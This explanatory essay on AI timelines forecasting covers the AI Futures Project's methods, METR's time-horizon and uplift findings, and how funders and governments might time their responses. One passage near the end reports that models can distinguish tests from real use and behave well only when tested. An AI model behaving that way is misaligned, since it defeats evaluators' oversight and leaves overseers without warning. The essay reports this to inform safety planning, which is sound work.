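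The second method uses METR's time horizons. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need and estimates how much effective computation it would take to reach it. In April Kokotajlo thought the requirement was an 80% horizon of one year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 10.4 doublings, or until autumn 2029 at four months each. His median was mid-2028, partly because in the model each doubling can take less time than the last. People disagree strongly about whether that will happen, and it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder.

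The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In August the index was rising by 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. It then guesses how much the company would earn when it first has an automated coder. Because the method ties revenue to ability rather than to the calendar, a shortage of data centres would push the forecast date back, as it should. But a company can also earn more without better models, by raising its prices or using more of its computing power to serve customers.

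Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead give the most weight to uplift because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide, and because uplift's growth seems closer to exponential. METR's February note on a simpler model also preferred uplift, arguing that even rough estimates would narrow the range of dates. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

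The first advantage matters because, as the table shows, raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The uplift method depends most on a good estimate of the doubling time, and estimates so far rely heavily on one company's staff surveys.

### What agreement between methods is worth

All three methods gave similar dates in August. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. He also moved his forecast a month earlier, because the pace of events relative to *AI 2027* pointed to a similar date.

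Agreement like this is weaker evidence than it looks. The same three people chose the inputs for every method, and any error in the project's assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms will improve would affect all of the methods. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing uplift inputs for the full one. The project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

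Averaging forecasts from different methods helps much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose three methods each predict a date with a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, averaging the three dates reduces the typical error to about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to about 1.9 years.

The forecasters allowed for some of this by adjusting the results. Lifland moved the date later. The project's earlier model had given late 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which now looked closer to the truth. Halstead cut the model's chance of an automated coder by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly because AI systems' poor judgement and unreliable behaviour might limit their usefulness even if their technical skills keep improving.

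### The project's dates since *AI 2027*

In August, Lifland said on *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI broadly better than humans was around 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. That median had moved somewhat later by the time they published in April 2025. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

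In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR had improved its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The model therefore affected his forecast twice, by extending the trend and by lowering the horizon he required. He may have learned something from using it that its measured horizon didn't capture, but making both changes risks counting the same evidence twice.

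The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. The project also decided to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some members had already been assuming this, while others had hardly thought about it. A change in what a forecast means can move the date without any new evidence, so readers comparing updates need to check for such changes.

### The surprise in November

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, moved the dates much further. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution implied less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

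They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
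| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's model that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method applies Bayes' rule by simulation. The project's model produces thousands of possible histories, and the forecasters discard those that don't match what METR found. If they also require the histories to show an effect of 1.2x in May, the forecast date is later, because progress must then have been growing more slowly.

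This procedure has two weaknesses. It keeps only a small fraction of the model's histories, and a result that was so unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed to predict the acceleration but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

Accepting METR's estimate of a 1.7x acceleration outright treats it as a fact and gives the earlier forecast no weight. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to an effect of 1.7x or more, and METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, that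 person should raise the chance to 20%. These error rates are invented, and few people should have trusted the August model enough to start at 4%.

### Good updating or overreaction?

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but now thinks people are overreacting. One reason is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more experiments to run. Tadepalli cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the usual computing power for experiments makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

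That is a good objection, but it explains only part of the acceleration. Doubling the computing power for experiments would speed up progress by 1.24x, which in multiplicative terms is just under a third of the way to 2x. Experiments would have needed far more than double the usual computing power to matter as much as AI did, which is what Tadepalli expects. But if the true acceleration was only 1.4x, doubling the computing power would explain nearly two-thirds of it.

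Tadepalli also doubts the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which reached 12x in informal polls in October. Even 7x would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep frontier models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x. But GPT-5.2 was already helping, so this figure leaves out the gain from earlier models. The uplift compared with having no AI must be higher, though probably far below 12x.

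Others drew more from the report. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson, who moved less on runaway takeoff than on dates, makes a more careful case by looking at each link in the feedback loop:

- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because labour grew a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
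- More labour produces more total research effort. The evidence here moved Davidson only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the most extreme view that computing power limits everything. But a shortage could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.
- More research effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger than before, because some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve.

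Something made progress faster, so people who doubt the first link should put more weight on the third, unless Anthropic also hired faster or used much more computing power for experiments. That exception brings the argument back to Tadepalli's point.

The direction of the November revision looks right, but its size is less certain. Almost every method in the table depends on evidence from one company, and outsiders can't see most of that evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which seems a more reasonable reading of the same evidence. The April revision was easier to justify because it followed several months of public measurements.

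Forecasters can also respond quickly to a noisy estimate without taking it at face value. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from a previous record of about five. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take the figure literally, but she said in March that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

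### When a plan should change

A better forecast doesn't always call for a different plan. In another invented example, a funder has to choose between a quick programme that improves monitoring and a slow one that trains new researchers. The numbers measure how much good each programme would do.

| Programme | Early world | Late world | Expected value at 30% early | Expected value at 46% early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
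| Quick | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Slow | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

The two programmes are equally good when the early world has a probability of one in three. Below that the funder should choose the slow programme, and above it the quick one. A large revision from 5% to 30% therefore doesn't change the choice, but a small one from 30% to 36% does.

If the funder has already started the slow programme, switching also means ending contracts, losing staff and hiring new ones. Suppose this disruption takes 2 points off the benefit of switching. At 46%, the quick programme is better by only about 1.5 points, so the funder should continue the slow one. Switching is worthwhile only above 50%. A funder who had started with the quick programme should switch to the slow one only below 17%. Between 17% and 50%, the funder should continue whichever programme it has already begun.

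Because switching programmes takes money and time, two funders with the same forecast and goals can reasonably run different programmes, and a forecast can move within a wide range without anyone having to react. When deciding whether to switch, a funder should ignore money already spent and count only what the change would take from now on and what the current programme could still achieve. A five-year doctoral programme in its fourth year needs only one more year to produce its first graduates, so it now competes with the quick projects.

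Lifland told AXRP that moving the AI Futures Project's story *AI 2027* to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the story kept its date even as Kokotajlo's median moved later. The group could easily adjust the computing figures late on. Planners can make their own plans easier to change by keeping the parts that depend on a date separate from the rest. For example, a training course with modules that can be replaced each year is easier to adapt than one designed around a single method.

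### Paying to find out more

Information is worth having if it could change a decision. Without further evidence, the funder would choose the slow programme, which has an expected value of 6.2 points. Suppose the funder could first wait to see whether a company releases the model that can run a week-long research project. There is a 39% chance of a release, in which case the funder would choose the quick programme, and a 61% chance of no release, in which case it would stay with the slow one. The expected value is then 6.8 points, so waiting is worth up to 0.6 points. If the delay would lose more than that, the funder should start now.

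Once the slow programme is running, the same observation on its own has no value, because a probability of 46% isn't high enough to justify the cost of switching. It would also have no value to a funder who began at 10%, since it would raise the probability only to 18%. Evidence is most valuable to people who are close to a break-even point and haven't yet committed to a plan.

Assessments like METR's look cheap compared with the spending they could improve. Lorica reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on METR's assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. If better information led Coefficient Giving to move 1% of this year's $1 billion or more to projects that do twice as much good, that information would be worth about $10 million. It would be worth more if Anthropic had redacted less, because other planners could then judge for themselves how much of the acceleration came from AI.

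### Reviews and gradual changes

Scheduled reviews let a planner correct a programme that no longer fits the evidence, without the repeated disruption of reconsidering everything after each new model. The AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts every quarter, although other work delayed its second-quarter update until August. It published its November update in a hurry because it thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. A funder could similarly review its plan every three or six months, or sooner if a signpost changes enough.

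It helps to write down the break-even probability before the review. Otherwise people may find reasons to lower it after reading an alarming report, or to raise it if they like the present programme.

A plan often depends more on the chance that AI arrives by a particular date than on the median date. In the list of ten dates above, replacing 2032 with 2036 and 2034 with 2037 moves the median from 2033 to 2036 or 2037, but the chance of arrival by 2030 is still 40%. Someone whose project matters only if AI arrives by 2030 therefore has no reason to change the plan.

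A funder with a mixed portfolio rarely faces a choice as stark as the one in the example. If returns diminish, even a small change in probability should shift the ideal division of money a little. The funder can avoid most of the switching costs by adjusting next year's grants and leaving existing ones alone. Individuals can't divide their time as easily as a funder divides money, so they should usually wait for a larger change in probability before leaving a job or a degree.

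Mowshowitz holds that any plan should, at minimum, need no more time than 2027 might allow and include a fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year. The November revision makes the time limit more urgent, but plans still need a fallback.

How new evidence affects a particular measure depends on the measure's break-even, the probability above which it is worthwhile. Starting early on security for model weights may be worthwhile at a 10% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027, in which case it was already worthwhile in August. Closing every programme that takes more than two years might require a 90% chance, which even Lifland and colleagues don't claim. The decisions to reopen now are those with break-evens between these two, such as whether to begin a new five-year project or move an experienced researcher onto monitoring.

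## Whether clear warning will come early enough to act on

A planner who knows the break-even point for a measure can wait until the evidence reaches it, but waiting is safe only if the warning time is longer than the response time. Warning time is the time between the evidence becoming clear enough to persuade the people who have to act and the danger arriving. Response time is how long those people need to check the evidence, agree on a measure and put it into effect.

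On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a safety measure that takes 18 months will be ready after five doublings, when models can complete tasks 32 times as long as when work began. Growth used to be slower. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days, about six and a half months, over its whole series of models. The table applies both rates to some response times.

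| Response | Time | Growth in horizons, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in horizons, doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot Act, from the September 11 attacks to signature | 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| An 18-month measure | 18 months | 32 times | 7 times |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from opening for signature to coming into force | 20 months | 47 times | 8 times |
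| EU AI Act, from proposal to coming into force | 40 months | 2,200 times | 70 times |
| The strongest security for model weights, by one estimate | 5 years | 100,000 times | 600 times |

The slowest responses take so long that the calculation stops being meaningful. If today's horizons grew 2,200 times, they would reach tasks that take a person about 30 years, and nobody knows what such a measurement would mean. Still, anyone who waits for a warning before starting on a comprehensive law or the strongest security is relying on slow progress. Even the 40 months counted for the AI Act don't include the full wait for enforcement. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's briefing on the report of that name, gives August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers, more than five years after the proposal.

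Suppose, as an invented example, that a danger appears when the best models reach a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, which is 6.2 doublings short of that, or 22 months at the present rate. A government that starts an 18-month measure today will finish four months before the danger appears. If it first spends six months arguing about the evidence, it will finish two months late. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because AI is speeding up AI research, the warning time falls to about 17 months, and even a government that starts today will finish about a month late.

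### How METR arrived at 27 hours

METR used to hire programmers and time them on its tasks, according to journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The hardest tasks, such as fixing the controls of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slipped, took about 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of these in February, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on what the model could do. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

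The November study therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR mostly had to estimate how long people would take on the new tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to try it.

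Judgement is even harder to measure. METR's staff found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. They still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks like these, so it can't predict how quickly models will improve at them. This is a serious gap in the warning system because judgement may be one of the last abilities AI needs before it can run research without people.

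Errors in measured time horizons change the projected dates fairly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by just over four months. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction moves the date by about a month.

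The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But the data couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The true growth in horizons could then be faster than METR's chart implies.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend line that includes the easier range could exaggerate future growth. But the best models passed that range some time ago, so this can't explain much of their recent progress.

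### What outsiders can't see

Benchmarks stop providing warning once models score close to the maximum. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the exam questions in MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. They can't get much higher by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A government that had relied on MMLU for warning would have seen almost no change in the past two years.

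Other tests may give warning too early. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, while real work depends on colleagues, unclear goals and old code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. In that data, models had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

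If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that models could handle tasks of a given length in real work about 18 months after they could in METR's tests. That would be enough time for the 18-month measure. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Critics have replied that some of the real tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be far ahead. The second reply matters for planners because a single company could start a takeoff.

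Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. A dangerous ability could therefore arrive well before or well after the average suggests.

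The public also learns about the best models late, because companies use them internally before release. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With the internal models included, the pace had risen to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon outsiders can measure is always too short by a factor of about 1.8. Evaluators inside the company could avoid this delay by testing models before release.

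Models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which announces a report by a large international group of experts. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its results could stay reassuring while the danger grows, and there might be no warning at all.

### Gradual or sudden takeoff

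How much warning people get also depends on whether takeoff is gradual, lasting years, or sudden, lasting months. Smooth progress isn't necessarily gradual. At the present rate, time horizons follow a smooth curve but grow tenfold in a year.

People who expect a gradual takeoff point out that AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can use reinforcement learning to train it on them. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in this way. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly concerned programming and mathematics, and it warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

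Bottlenecks are the other main argument. Suppose AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast as people, and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%, of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it five times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly says that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in code and experiments.

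Those who expect a sudden takeoff reply that the human share won't stay at 20%. If it falls to 5%, the limit on the speed-up rises from five times to 20 times. A bottleneck could therefore slow progress for a while and then ease quickly, which would leave less warning than steady acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR concluded nothing it saw at Anthropic would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

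Experiments are beginning to replace staff surveys as evidence of how much AI speeds up research. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method doesn't rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them, but the pilot covered only one task, and its result could be timed by a computer, which is the kind of work AI does best.

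OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Together with METR's findings, this is good evidence that AI speeds up research. It doesn't yet show whether the acceleration will compound, because the work people still do is the hardest to measure.

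Even well-informed people were surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. Yet about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. The warning was public, but many people didn't believe it until an outside group had spent 11 weeks confirming it. Planners should include such delays in the response time.

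### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves rapidly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Waiting is especially risky when nobody can undo the result. BISI's briefing cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, of which only 3% have any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% have a high potential for misuse, and well over half of those are fully open source, so nobody can recall them.

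A ratio helps to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. Suppose a measure costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is higher than *C*/*L*. If the loss is 20 times the cost, that threshold is 5%.

Suppose planners think the danger is 4% likely, so they don't act. Then they get a warning that would appear 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The probability rises to one in seven, or about 14%, and they should act. Six out of seven such warnings will be false, so a long run of false alarms doesn't show that the planners were wrong to respond.

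Delay raises the probability of danger needed to justify the measure. If the measure has only a 50% chance of being ready in time, it prevents half as much loss on average, so the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. If that chance drops below 5%, the measure isn't worth starting even when everyone is certain the danger is real. Waiting for proof can therefore rule out a slow measure that would have been a good choice a year earlier.

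Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, and *C* has to include the trust people lose after each false alarm. The calculation is most useful for ranking measures by the probability needed to justify them. Incident reporting is cheap and easy to reverse, so a small probability is enough. A long halt to development requires a much higher probability, unless the possible loss is enormous.

Governments can also shorten the response. If drafting a law and training inspectors in advance cut an 18-month response to nine months, horizons would grow less than sixfold before the measure took effect, rather than 32-fold.

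### What the alarms of 2026 changed

Companies reacted to this year's incidents faster than governments did. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later delayed a run without an incident prompting it. The UN Security Council met in the autumn, but the main AI laws in force, California's and the EU's, predate these events. At METR's estimated rate of growth, AI time horizons would have roughly doubled between the summer and Amodei's outline for American legislation. Congress would still have to turn that outline into a bill and pass it.

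Companies also began to disclose more. In November, OpenAI published a second report on AI's role in its own research, covering how much its staff use agents, what this costs and what they produce. Naam says Google is starting to release similar data. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, despite the redactions. Some of this might have happened without the alarms, but the added disclosure should make the next warning easier to confirm.

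There is much less evidence that the alarms have changed the overall pace. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, amid calls to slow down. OpenAI wrote in a September report that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, but also that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
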